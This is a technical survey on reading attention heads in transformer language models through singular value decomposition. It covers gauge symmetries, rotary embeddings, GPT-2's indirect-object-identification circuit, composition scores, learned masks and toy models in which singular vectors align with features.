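A head turns the attending token's vector x into a query, W_Q x, and the other token's vector y into a key, W_K y. Both lie in the head's small internal space, which has 64 dimensions in GPT-2, and their dot product gives the attention score. Now take any invertible matrix A that acts on this internal space. Replace W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by A⁻ᵀW_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ. The product of the new matrices is

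(AW_Q)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀW_K) = W_QᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K

so every score stays the same for every pair of tokens. Values and outputs have the same freedom. For any invertible B, one can replace W_V by BW_V and W_O by W_O B⁻¹, and the OV matrix doesn't change. If the head has query, key or value biases, they change along with their matrices.

For a small example, let W_Q = diag(2, 1), W_K = I and A = diag(0.1, 1).

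| | Original head | After applying A |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | diag(2, 1) | diag(0.2, 1) |
| W_K | diag(1, 1) | diag(10, 1) |
| W_QᵀW_K | diag(2, 1) | diag(2, 1) |
| Query for x = (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.2, 1) |
| Key for y = (3, 4) | (3, 4) | (30, 4) |
| Score | 10 | 10 |

The top singular direction of W_Q moves from the first coordinate to the second, but the head's behavior stays the same. If we simplify each version by keeping only the top singular term of W_Q, the original head's score becomes 2x₁y₁ and the other's becomes x₂y₂, so two versions that behaved identically now have scores that depend on different coordinates.

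### What is arbitrary and what is fixed

The matrix A can do more than swap the order of two directions. If W_Q has full rank, the right A can give it any positive singular values, along any perpendicular directions in its row space. The possible versions of W_Q have only that row space in common. The head's internal directions are also arbitrary. The products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V stay fixed, and so do their singular values and, apart from signs and ties, their singular vectors.

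The practical rule is therefore to decompose the product of the paired matrices. Sanyal and colleagues decompose the query-key product because the two matrices affect the softmax only through it. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* instead decomposes each head's four matrices separately, so the directions it labels depend partly on how training divided each product between its two matrices.

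Training may make this split less arbitrary. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) points out that weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which rotations leave unchanged but other choices of A can change. In the example, the squared entries of W_Q and W_K sum to 7 in the original head and to about 102 after applying A. The smallest possible sum for this product is 6, which W_Q = W_K = diag(√2, 1) achieves. At this minimum, the directions that W_Q reads most strongly are the left singular vectors of the QK matrix, and its singular values are the square roots of the QK matrix's. The SVD of W_Q alone would therefore find the right directions if weight decay fully balanced the two factors. Trained heads may not reach this balance, but decomposing the product works either way.

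### Comparing one head with another

Each head has its own A and B, so the fifth internal coordinate of one head has no relation to the fifth coordinate of another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with two free 64×64 matrices each, for a total of 1,179,648 free parameters. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) also includes one rotation shared by the whole residual stream and counts 1,473,409 redundant parameters, about 1.3% of the model.

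These rotations cause problems when people merge two models by averaging their weights. For example, a head and a copy with A = −I, which flips the signs of W_Q and W_K, behave identically, but their averaged query and key weights are zero. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) rotates each head of one model to match the other model before averaging, which improved the merged models on language and vision tasks.

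The subspaces of the residual stream that heads read from and write to stay the same under any A or B, and all heads share the same stream, so one can compare these subspaces directly across heads.

Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one W_K and one W_V but keep their own W_Q and W_O. These heads must also share A and B, so their internal coordinates are comparable within the group. Their QK matrices read keys from the same subspace, but the SVD of each head's QK matrix generally gives different axes for that subspace.

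### Rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, so one QK matrix applies at every distance. Most current language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead. Each head groups its internal coordinates into pairs and treats each pair as a plane. Before taking the dot product, it rotates queries and keys within each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some planes turn quickly from one token to the next and others slowly. The score then depends on position only through the distance Δ between the two tokens:

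xᵀM(Δ)y, where M(Δ) = W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K

and R(Δ) rotates every plane by its angle for that distance. The head now has a family of QK matrices, one for each distance. The usual product, W_QᵀW_K, is M(0), which applies only when a token attends to itself.

Matrices in this family can have very different SVDs. Suppose W_Q = W_K = diag(2, 1), and the head's single plane turns by 90 degrees per token. Then M(0) = diag(4, 1), which has a clear top direction. One token away, the matrix is [0, −2; 2, 0], which has no top direction because both of its singular values are 2.

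The subspaces are more stable. Sanyal and colleagues point out that R(Δ) acts inside the head, so no M(Δ) can read a direction that W_Q or W_K doesn't already read. RoPE only changes how the head combines these directions.

RoPE also leaves far less freedom in A. To preserve every M(Δ), A must commute with all the rotations R(Δ). Bento and Seabra show that this reduces the free rotations to one angle per plane. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) also allows one positive scaling factor per plane. For a head with 128 internal dimensions, this cuts the free numbers in A from 16,384 to 128. The matrix diag(0.1, 1) is no longer allowed if its two coordinates form a plane, because it scales them unequally. Since a given plane turns at the same speed in every head, one can compare planes across heads, though not directions within a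 plane. Values and outputs keep their full freedom because RoPE doesn't affect them.

This matters when someone edits a head based on the SVD of M(0), as Sanyal and colleagues do for Llama-2-7B. Their formula replaces the rows of W_Q with √σᵢuᵢᵀ and the rows of W_K with √σᵢvᵢᵀ for the terms they keep. In GPT-2 this would just be another choice of A. With RoPE, the replacement puts different directions into each rotating pair, so the scores at nonzero distances would generally change even if no terms were dropped. One can avoid this by replacing W_Q with W_Q UUᵀ and W_K with W_K VVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are the singular vectors to keep. This gives the same truncated M(0) without changing the head's coordinates.

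Sanyal and colleagues report that truncating layers 8–11 raised perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.58, while truncating layers 4–7 raised it to 8.11. If they applied the formula as written, these increases reflect both the dropped terms and the change of coordinates.

### Measuring overlap with the projection kernel

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* uses the subspaces to find heads that work together. If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the subspace one head writes to, and the columns of U′ are one for the subspace a later head reads from, the projection kernel is

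‖UᵀU′‖² (Frobenius norm)

The kernel is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and equals their dimension, 64 in GPT-2 small, if they coincide. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's stream would have a kernel of about 64²/768, or 5.3. The kernel doesn't depend on the choice of basis, so neither A nor B affects it.

The researchers tested the kernel on GPT-2 small, using 36 labeled heads. Some had been labeled in earlier work on one language task, and the researchers added others that scored highly as induction heads or as heads that attend to the previous token. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers by overlap and measured how well the top pairs picked out these 36 heads. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be roughly 0.25 for a random one. They compared the kernel with the Composition Score that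 Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2021, which uses the full QK and OV matrices, and with a simpler version that uses only the two factors in question, such as W_O and W_Q. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general measures of how alike two matrices are.

| Measure | Output to query | Output to key | Output to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| Composition Score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
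| Simpler Composition Score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 |

The simpler Composition Score measures the same overlap as the kernel but weights each direction by its singular value in W_O, W_Q, W_K or W_V. A and B can change these singular values. The kernel ignores them, which improved the ranking considerably for queries and keys but not for values, where three of the other measures beat the kernel.

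The kernel also had the best average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M (0.268, against 0.224 for the runner-up) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.222). The test counts every unlabeled head as a mistake, even if that head actually works with another one. The kernel also gives all directions equal weight, so it can't distinguish a direction a head uses heavily from one it barely uses.

### Measuring how much position matters

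Bento's invariant, ρ, measures how much a head's QK matrix changes with distance:

ρ = average over Δ of ‖M(Δ) − M(0)‖² / ‖M(0)‖²

again with Frobenius norms, for distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the model's context length. If ρ is zero, the scores are the same at all of these distances.

Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head, the kind that continues repeated text. In all four models, heads with lower ρ tended to have higher induction scores.

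| Model | Rank correlation | Ten strongest induction heads lie in |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The relationship is real, and computing ρ doesn't require running the models, but the finding is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. Bento tested only induction heads, and any head that matches content regardless of distance should also have a low ρ. In Mistral-7B, the 30% of heads with the lowest ρ number about 300, so ρ can narrow the search for induction heads but can't identify them.

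Bento also used ρ to choose which heads to modify with YaRN, a method for extending a model's context. Modifying only the half with the highest ρ raised Mistral-7B's perplexity on short texts from 7.63 to 12.92, while modifying all the heads raised it to 19.37. But modifying fewer heads might do less damage regardless of which ones are chosen, and Bento doesn't report a comparison with a random half.

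For spectral reading, ρ could be more useful as a check on M(0). If ρ is small, M(0) is close to the QK matrix at most of the sampled distances, and singular vectors whose singular values are far enough from the others will also be similar. If ρ is large, the SVD of M(0) may describe little of what the head does at other distances.

### When several heads share a function

Decomposing the right product still describes only one head, and heads don't always correspond one-to-one with functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three unrelated functions. It connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, connects the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. An SVD might separate these functions if they use perpendicular directions. But if one function is spread over several heads, no decomposition of a single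 head can recover it.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan call this attention-head superposition. They trained one-layer transformers on rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A head that attends to the 0 copies the same information whatever the current token is, so it can't follow both rules alone. When there were more rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading.

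Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* explained how a simpler model with two heads solves the task. One head attends to the current token and promotes the answer that would be right if a 0 had appeared, so 1 promotes 4 and 2 promotes 5. The other head attends to the 0 if there is one, and then adds nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. Trained models divide the rules between the heads less neatly. The team was no longer certain that "superposition" was the best name for this, because two heads can handle many such rules exactly.

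The warning about single heads still holds. A perfect decomposition of the first head's OV matrix would show that 1 promotes 4, but not that this effect requires an earlier 0. That condition depends on where the second head attends and on whether the two heads' outputs cancel.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (Greenspan and Wynroe, 2023) describes a model in which two attention heads together produce an answer that neither head's OV matrix contains by itself. The model sees two tokens from 1 to 4 and must produce an answer that depends on the pair. One head attends to whichever token comes first in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other uses the order 1, 4, 3, 2. If the input contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3 and promotes the answers for the pairs (3, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 1). The second attends to 4 and promotes the answers for (4, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 2).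 The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote. A single head can also learn this task if it has at least four internal dimensions.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a third toy model, which mixes five known heads into two. The resulting arrangement was much like those in the toy models of feature superposition, and it tended to appear only when the original heads' OV matrices were sparse.

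The evidence from a real language model is less direct. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained 100,000 features to reproduce what attention layers in an 18-layer transformer do, letting each feature draw on any mixture of a layer's heads. Restricting each feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same error and made the features harder to interpret. Some of this advantage is expected because a mixture of heads is more flexible than one head, and the researchers consider the result moderate evidence for superposition. They also found signs of sharing between layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the heads of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error.

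## A GPT-2 circuit that runs through several layers

When the heads that share a function are in different layers, one head's output becomes part of another's input. The best-studied example is how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which attention heads GPT-2 small uses for it, so researchers can check singular vectors against a circuit that others found by different means. Head 9.6 below means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. The main steps are:

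1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads such as 3.0 attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat.
2. At the last word, "to", four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and copy this signal to "to".
3. Also at "to", the name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to a name and copy it to the output. The inhibition signal steers them away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

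### Why separate SVDs don't compose

Suppose an earlier matrix A = diag(10, 1) writes to the stream, and a later matrix B = diag(0, 1) reads what A wrote. Then BA = diag(0, 1). A's top direction accounts for 99% of its squared Frobenius norm, but only its weakest direction passes through B. If we kept only the top term of A, B's output would be zero.

In general, let the SVDs be A = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ and B = Σ τⱼpⱼqⱼᵀ. Their product is

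BA = Σ τⱼσᵢ(qⱼ·uᵢ) pⱼvᵢᵀ

summed over all pairs of i and j. The overlap qⱼ·uᵢ determines how much of what A writes along uᵢ passes through B's term j, and neither SVD contains this number. Many heads also read from the same stream, so A's directions have no single order of importance. One later head may depend on a direction that another ignores.

The Composition Score of Elhage and colleagues measures the connection between two whole matrices as ‖BA‖/(‖B‖‖A‖), with Frobenius norms. In the example it is 1/√101, or about 0.10, which looks like a weak connection. Scoring A's two terms separately gives 0 for the top term and 1, the highest possible score, for the other. For a single term σuvᵀ, the score simplifies to

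‖Bu‖/‖B‖

The singular value cancels, so the score measures only how well the write direction u matches what B reads. It doesn't depend on how strongly or how often the head writes along u.

B depends on where the signal enters the later head. If the signal affects what the head copies, as in step 2, B is the OV matrix (value composition). If it enters through the attending token, as in step 3, B is the transpose of the QK matrix (query composition). If it enters through the attended token, as when a previous token head feeds an induction head, B is the QK matrix itself (key composition).

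### Testing single directions as channels

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, first tried the score on whole matrices in GPT-2 small. Heads that interact on IOI did not reliably score higher than random ones, so the results were too noisy to use. They got clearer results by splitting each earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 SVD terms. For name mover 9.9, the third term of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. The other inhibition heads also each had one dominant term, and duplicate token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads mainly through its second and third terms. However, previous token head 4.11 had no dominant term for induction head 5.5.

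These peaks are some evidence that the SVD's own axes are meaningful, which GPT-2's word lists could not provide. Rotating the axes of a head's 64 write directions doesn't change the total of their squared scores, only how evenly it is spread among them. With randomly rotated axes, the highest of the 64 scores would typically be about three standard deviations above the average. A peak of five standard deviations suggests that the later head reads something close to that singular vector.

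Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. They measured inhibition as head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", which averaged about 0.7 in the unmodified model. Removing the best-matching term from a single inhibition head lowered this score by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where it made little difference. They also tried keeping only one term in each inhibition head. The score was about 0.3 when they kept the best-matching terms and 0.04 when they kept the terms with the largest singular values. Choosing terms by singular value would therefore have missed almost all of this mechanism, even though the mechanism does use singular vectors.

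They also replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with multiples of its second write direction. Moving one way along this direction made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The direction therefore encodes a position in the sentence, and both of its ends are meaningful. Randomly chosen heads and other terms didn't have this effect.

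Such interventions can mislead, because pushing activations along a direction may trigger a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes this problem and proposes measurements that help detect it. Merullo and colleagues made these measurements by swapping the values along the inhibition directions between minimally different prompts. On average, this removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the two names, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. Without any optimization, the singular directions came fairly close to a direction optimized for this purpose, which removed 111.5% and switched the name in 45.1% of cases.

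You can't tell from a high composition score what a connection does. The top term of head 8.3 also matches 9.9 strongly, but removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to plausible continuations. At "eating" it attends to an earlier "pork", and at "drinking" it attends to "pork" much less. Adding its write direction to the stream changed 9.9's attention only slightly and inconsistently, so it remains unclear what this connection does.

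One direction also isn't always enough. In a second task, the model reads a list of objects, then the same list with one object missing, and has to name the missing object. Scaling a single inhibition direction could only move head 9.9's attention to the first or last object. With three directions together, each object had its own region of the three-dimensional space, though the regions began to break up at about nine or ten objects. Setting the three values according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. Because this intervention uses the answer, it shows that the space controls the choice, but not that the model could find the right point itself. For longer lists, the natural unit seems to be the subspace rather than any single singular vector.

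### Tracing attention backward from each prompt

Composition scores use only the weights, so they are the same for every prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, choose directions separately for each prompt. They take one attention score, such as the one from the token "to" to the token "Mary", and split it into 64 terms σₖ(uₖ·x)(vₖ·y). They find the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less, discard it as noise, and keep the rest. Usually 20 or fewer terms remain, often only two or three.

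The rule partly explains this small number. If the terms are 6, 3, 2 and −5, the last three sum to zero, so the rule keeps only the 6, although three terms raise the score. Better evidence is that heads reuse the same terms across prompts. Inhibition head 8.6 relies on about six terms, and previous token head 4.11 mostly on one. Duplicate token head 3.0 uses a wide range, as expected for a head that compares whole tokens. When these heads are not attending strongly to any token, their scores depend on entirely different terms. The number of terms is also small on ordinary text.

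The method then traces the signal back to earlier heads. It projects each earlier head's output onto the selected directions, keeps the smallest set of heads that supplies 70% of the total, and repeats the process from those heads. Without the selection step, a very large number of earlier heads seemed to contribute, and the known connections were not visible. With the selection step, head 8.6 stood out as a source for name movers 9.9 and 10.0. When the tracing started from three name movers and used 256 prompts, the most frequent connections linked 21 heads, 11 of them in the known circuit. The procedure could have found 16 heads in that circuit, so precision was 0.52 and recall was 0.69.

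To test single connections, Franco and Crovella removed or doubled the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the selected subspace. Removing it usually made the model worse at IOI, and doubling it improved performance. For some connections into head 9.6, however, removal lowered the attention score as expected but improved performance. The edits were tiny, and the residual stream at the later head's input generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 with its unedited version. The experiments compare the selected singular vectors with others from the same head, so they are better evidence for the selection than for using singular vectors as the axes.

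Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, state the goal more exactly. For a head that attends to a given token, they seek the smallest subspace and set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, explains that they decompose the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Like the softmax, this difference doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount. With this method, they also found signals that make heads attend to the first token when those heads have nothing to copy.

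This measure is still only a linear stand-in for attention. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use the actual softmax weights in a method called ACC++. They pair every earlier component with every singular direction, estimate how much each pair contributes to the attention weight, and remove the strongest pairs until the weight falls below a threshold. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the average circuit shrank from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 components and 154 connections. Most signals now use a single singular direction, though ACC++ also favors small sets because it removes directions one by one and stops early.

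The smaller circuits show that the same head can respond to different signals on different prompts. GPT-2's circuits fall into two groups, depending on whether the correct name comes first or second. The signals that head 9.9 receives at the attending token in one group have a negative cosine similarity with those in the other. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that opposite ends of one direction encode the two positions. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", while the descriptions are more general when the correct name comes first.

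Such descriptions are only suggestive. To test them, a language model judged whether each description fit various passages. For 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, it accepted the description significantly more often for passages that strongly activated the signal than for random ones. The share was 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. Even a vague description can pass this test. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so its circuits have gaps wherever MLPs are involved.

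For models with rotary position embeddings, Franco and colleagues rotate the tokens' vectors and keep one QK matrix per head, which gives the correct attention scores at every distance between tokens. But a singular vector of that matrix then corresponds to different directions in the residual stream at different positions, so "the same direction" has a weaker meaning than in GPT-2.

The 2024 study suggests that training may align singular vectors with the features a head has to detect. This is easier to test when the features are known.

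### Learned masks over all singular directions

Both lines of work start from particular heads. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi instead consider all of GPT-2 small at once. They take the SVD of every head's QK and OV matrices and of both matrices in every MLP, after adding an extra coordinate for the biases. Each singular term gets a mask m between 0 and 1. They freeze the model's weights and train only the masks to minimize

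KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ Σ m

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. The second part of the formula pushes masks toward zero, and a direction counts as removed if its mask ends at 0.01 or less.

The experiments covered three tasks, including a greater-than task and a pronoun task. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" so that the second year is later than the first. In the pronoun task, it completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Exact match is how often the masked model makes the same prediction as the original.

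| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, masked | Accuracy, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | 0.33 | not reported | not reported |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The masked model stays close to the original on pronouns. It loses nine points of accuracy on IOI and changes almost a quarter of the predictions. Exact match is much lower on the greater-than task, at 0.33, but many years are valid answers there, so a small shift in probabilities can change the top choice. Without an accuracy figure, we can't tell whether the masked model still picks later years.

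Many directions remain even at these percentages. GPT-2 small has 64 QK terms and 65 OV terms in each of its 144 heads (the extra OV term comes from the biases) and 1,537 terms in each of its 12 MLPs, or about 37,000 in total. Removing 91.3% leaves roughly 3,200 for IOI. The paper also gives a higher figure of 98.7%, but it includes directions whose singular values were already zero.

### What a sparse mask proves

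The model may still use a direction whose mask is zero. In OV and MLP matrices, a mask of m gives the model m times the true signal plus 1 − m times the signal from a "corrupted" prompt, which is similar but has a different answer. A direction that does the same thing on both prompts, such as tracking grammar, can therefore get a mask of zero even if the model would fail without it. Masking identifies directions that distinguish one answer from another, which is not enough to meet the ablation test for a mechanism.

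Many directions could be removed with any choice of axes. Suppose only 20 of the 144 heads matter for a task. Dropping the other 124 removes 86% of the attention directions, however those heads are divided, so the SVD's axes matter only within the 20 that remain. Dropping whole heads probably explains part of the result, because heads outside the known IOI circuit received masks near zero on all their directions.

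Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned masks gave a substantially lower KL divergence than keeping either the directions with the largest singular values or a random selection of directions, but their tables don't include those numbers. The comparison with singular values fits what Merullo and colleagues found in the inhibition heads. But both baselines are at a disadvantage because neither uses the task's data. A fairer control would train masks the same way over rotated axes, or over neurons in the MLPs.

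### Three directions in head 9.6

Within name mover 9.6, Ahmad and colleagues pick out three QK directions with high masks and describe what each contributes to the attention score.

| Direction | Mask | Proposed role | Pattern on IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.53 | Start of the text | Very high for the first token, low or negative for the rest |
| 7th | 0.64 | Names against actions | +3.5 on average for names, −4.4 for words like "went" |
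| 28th | 0.97 | Salience of names | 4.1 to 5.7 for first mentions in the examples |

The 28th direction has the highest mask of the three, but its label fits only roughly. The word "and" scores between 2.9 and 3.9, while the second mention of "Kevin" scores 2.1, so the direction doesn't cleanly separate names from other words. The seventh direction separates its two groups much better.

These descriptions come from observing activations, and high activations don't guarantee a high mask. On the greater-than task, the 26th direction of head 9.1 scores the earlier year's last two digits highest in 91% of prompts, yet its mask is about 0.00003. This direction may duplicate others, and the penalty on masks would then remove it even though it takes part in the computation. The retained directions are therefore one sufficient set, and the model may also use directions outside that set.

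### Swapping "he" and "she"

The pronoun task shows why a direction's word list and singular value are not enough to determine its role. The top OV direction of head 11.7 has a singular value of 22.07, and its word list contains "herself", "her" and "She". Its mask is almost zero because its input reading averages 0.755 on "he" prompts and 0.774 on "she" prompts, so the head writes about 17 units along this direction in both cases. The top direction of head 10.9 has a similar word list and a singular value of only 9.15. But its reading averages −0.273 for "he" and 0.652 for "she", so the head writes about −2.5 or +6.0 units, and the mask is 1. Only the second direction helps the model choose between the pronouns, though the first may still affect how likely "she" is on every prompt.

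To test causality, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the readings of several pronoun directions with their averages from prompts of the opposite gender. They added the resulting change, sometimes scaled by a constant, to the final residual stream. Before the change, the logit gap (the correct pronoun's logit minus the other pronoun's) averaged 2.53 on "he" prompts and 2.84 on "she" prompts.

| Multiplier | Gap on "he" prompts | Switched to "she" | Gap on "she" prompts | Switched to "he" |
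|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |

The row with a multiplier of 1 is the most informative, because it uses values that occur in the model. In that row, the directions account for most of the choice of "he", but the model still prefers "she" on nearly all "she" prompts, so other parts of the network must contribute to that choice. The larger multipliers support only the weaker claim that one can steer the model with these directions.

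Some effect on the logits was to be expected, as in Millidge and Black's "fire" experiment, because the chosen directions write toward the words in question. The size of the effect at natural strength is informative, but adding the change just before the unembedding bypasses any later layers that would normally read these directions.

*Beyond Components* acknowledges several of these limits. It treats every matrix independently, which may hide behavior that depends on several components, as IOI does. Its masks can only rescale fixed axes, so unlike methods that learn directions from activations, they can't find a mechanism that lies between two singular vectors. The paper also says the assumption that singular directions correspond to subroutines "lacks formal justification".

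## Attention heads trained on known features

Franco and colleagues provide part of that justification in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (ICML 2026). They trained small attention heads on features they had defined, proved when the singular vectors of a head's QK matrix should match those features, and tested one consequence in GPT-2 and Pythia. Their results don't cover OV or MLP matrices.

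### A toy model with one head

They started from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, in which a network learns a direction for each feature and reconstructs the features from the weighted sum of those directions. They used that sum as a token's vector.

They added an attention head that compares one query token, r, with each of several key tokens, s. The researchers choose which features the head should respond to by setting a target strength Tᵢⱼ for each pair. If feature i has strength fᵢ in the query and feature j has strength gⱼ in the key, the target score is

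Σ Tᵢⱼ fᵢ gⱼ

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the attention error, which measures how far the head's attention weights are from those the target scores would give. The network learns the features' directions and the head's weights together, so one can compare the two directly.

Without an attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then added a head that should attend only when one chosen feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, whose left singular vector pointed along the query feature and right singular vector along the key feature. Both features had also become orthogonal to the other 18.

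A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, with target strengths falling from 26 to 7 in steps of one. All 40 features in these pairs matched singular vectors, and the singular values were in the same order as the target strengths. In further runs of the smaller model, the match held for different head sizes, context lengths, numbers of features and random seeds. It failed when each feature appeared in less than about 4% of tokens, because the pairs then occurred too rarely for the head to learn them.

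### What the theorem proves

For a single pair, Franco and colleagues derive the singular vectors exactly. Hold the features fixed, and let x₁, x₂, … be the unit directions that can occur in the query and y₁, y₂, … those that can occur in a key. The head should attend when x₁ and y₁ are both present. Ideally, its QK matrix M would give x₁ᵀMy₁ = 1 and xᵢᵀMyⱼ = 0 for every other pair. With more features than dimensions, this is generally impossible. The least-squares best attempt is

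M = (Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ

where Σ_X is the sum of all the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, and Σ_Y is the same for the keys. Theorem 1 uses a multiple of this M to generate the target attention weights. It proves that a head trained on them has only one best QK matrix, the same multiple of M. Since M has rank one, its singular vectors are

u₁ ∝ Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and v₁ ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹y₁

The proof relies on the fact that softmax outputs stay the same only if every key's score changes by the same amount. Any other matrix would produce different attention weights on some inputs.

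The whitening by Σ_X⁻¹ and Σ_Y⁻¹ is therefore part of the target that the theorem assumes. In the experiments, the target scores come from the feature strengths, and the head usually can't reproduce those scores exactly when features overlap. The theorem explains what a good solution to these runs looks like, but it doesn't strictly cover them.

### A feature and its detector

Suppose the query can contain two features 60° apart, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.87). Then

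Σ_X = [1.25, 0.43; 0.43, 0.75]

and Σ_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −0.58). The dot product of this vector with x₁ is 1, and with x₂ it is 0. The singular vector u₁ therefore lies at a right angle to the interfering feature and 30° away from the feature it detects. A vector pointing straight along x₁ would also respond to x₂, at half strength.

Even when a singular vector is exactly right for detecting a feature, it may not point along that feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues describe the same problem in brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first isolates the brain signal, so the best detector has weights (1, −1). The second sensor gets a weight as large in magnitude as the first, even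 though it records none of the brain signal.

In another of their examples, two experimental conditions differ only in the first of two channels, but the noise in the channels is correlated. The best detector has weights (1, 2), which point 63° away from the direction in which the conditions differ. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

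Haufe and colleagues show that the direction of a detector w's signal is proportional to Cw, where C is the covariance of the data. In the 60° example, multiplying u₁ by Σ_X gives a multiple of x₁. Theorem 1 assumes that features occur independently and equally often, which makes the tokens' covariance proportional to Σ_X, so one can estimate Σ_X up to scale from activations. In a language model, features are correlated and some are much more common than others. Cw is then the direction in which tokens vary with the detector's output, which may mix several features.

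The detector is the right vector for measuring how an earlier head affects an attention score, because the score depends on the input only through its dot products with the singular vectors. But translating u₁ into words, or adding it to the residual stream to imitate the feature, requires converting it first.

The two directions coincide when the features are spread evenly, meaning that Σ_X is a multiple of the identity, as it is for the regular pentagon of five features in a plane. The SVD of the matrix that embeds those features can't identify any of them. But a head trained to detect just one would have a singular vector pointing exactly along it, because the head's matrix, unlike the embedding matrix, depends on which feature the head has to detect.

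### Why several pairs can match

Theorem 1 covers only one pair. With more than one, overlapping features are a problem again. In the 60° example, the detector for x₂ is (0, 1.15), which is 120° from the detector for x₁. Singular vectors have to be perpendicular, so they can't match both detectors. For several pairs to match, the feature directions have to change.

Franco and colleagues followed a run of the toy model with 20 features, 10 dimensions and four pairs of decreasing target strength. The top left singular vector reached its feature's direction at around step 1,500, while the feature itself hardly changed. The next singular vector kept turning until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly shifted too. The remaining pairs followed in order of strength.

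They attribute the right angles to the reconstruction loss, which penalizes overlap between features. Theorem 3 supports this in a case with only two pairs. It assumes that the first pair already matches singular vectors and adds an explicit penalty on the overlap between the two key features. If the second pair can reach the lowest attention loss with its key feature perpendicular to the first pair's, then the two key features must be perpendicular in the best solution.

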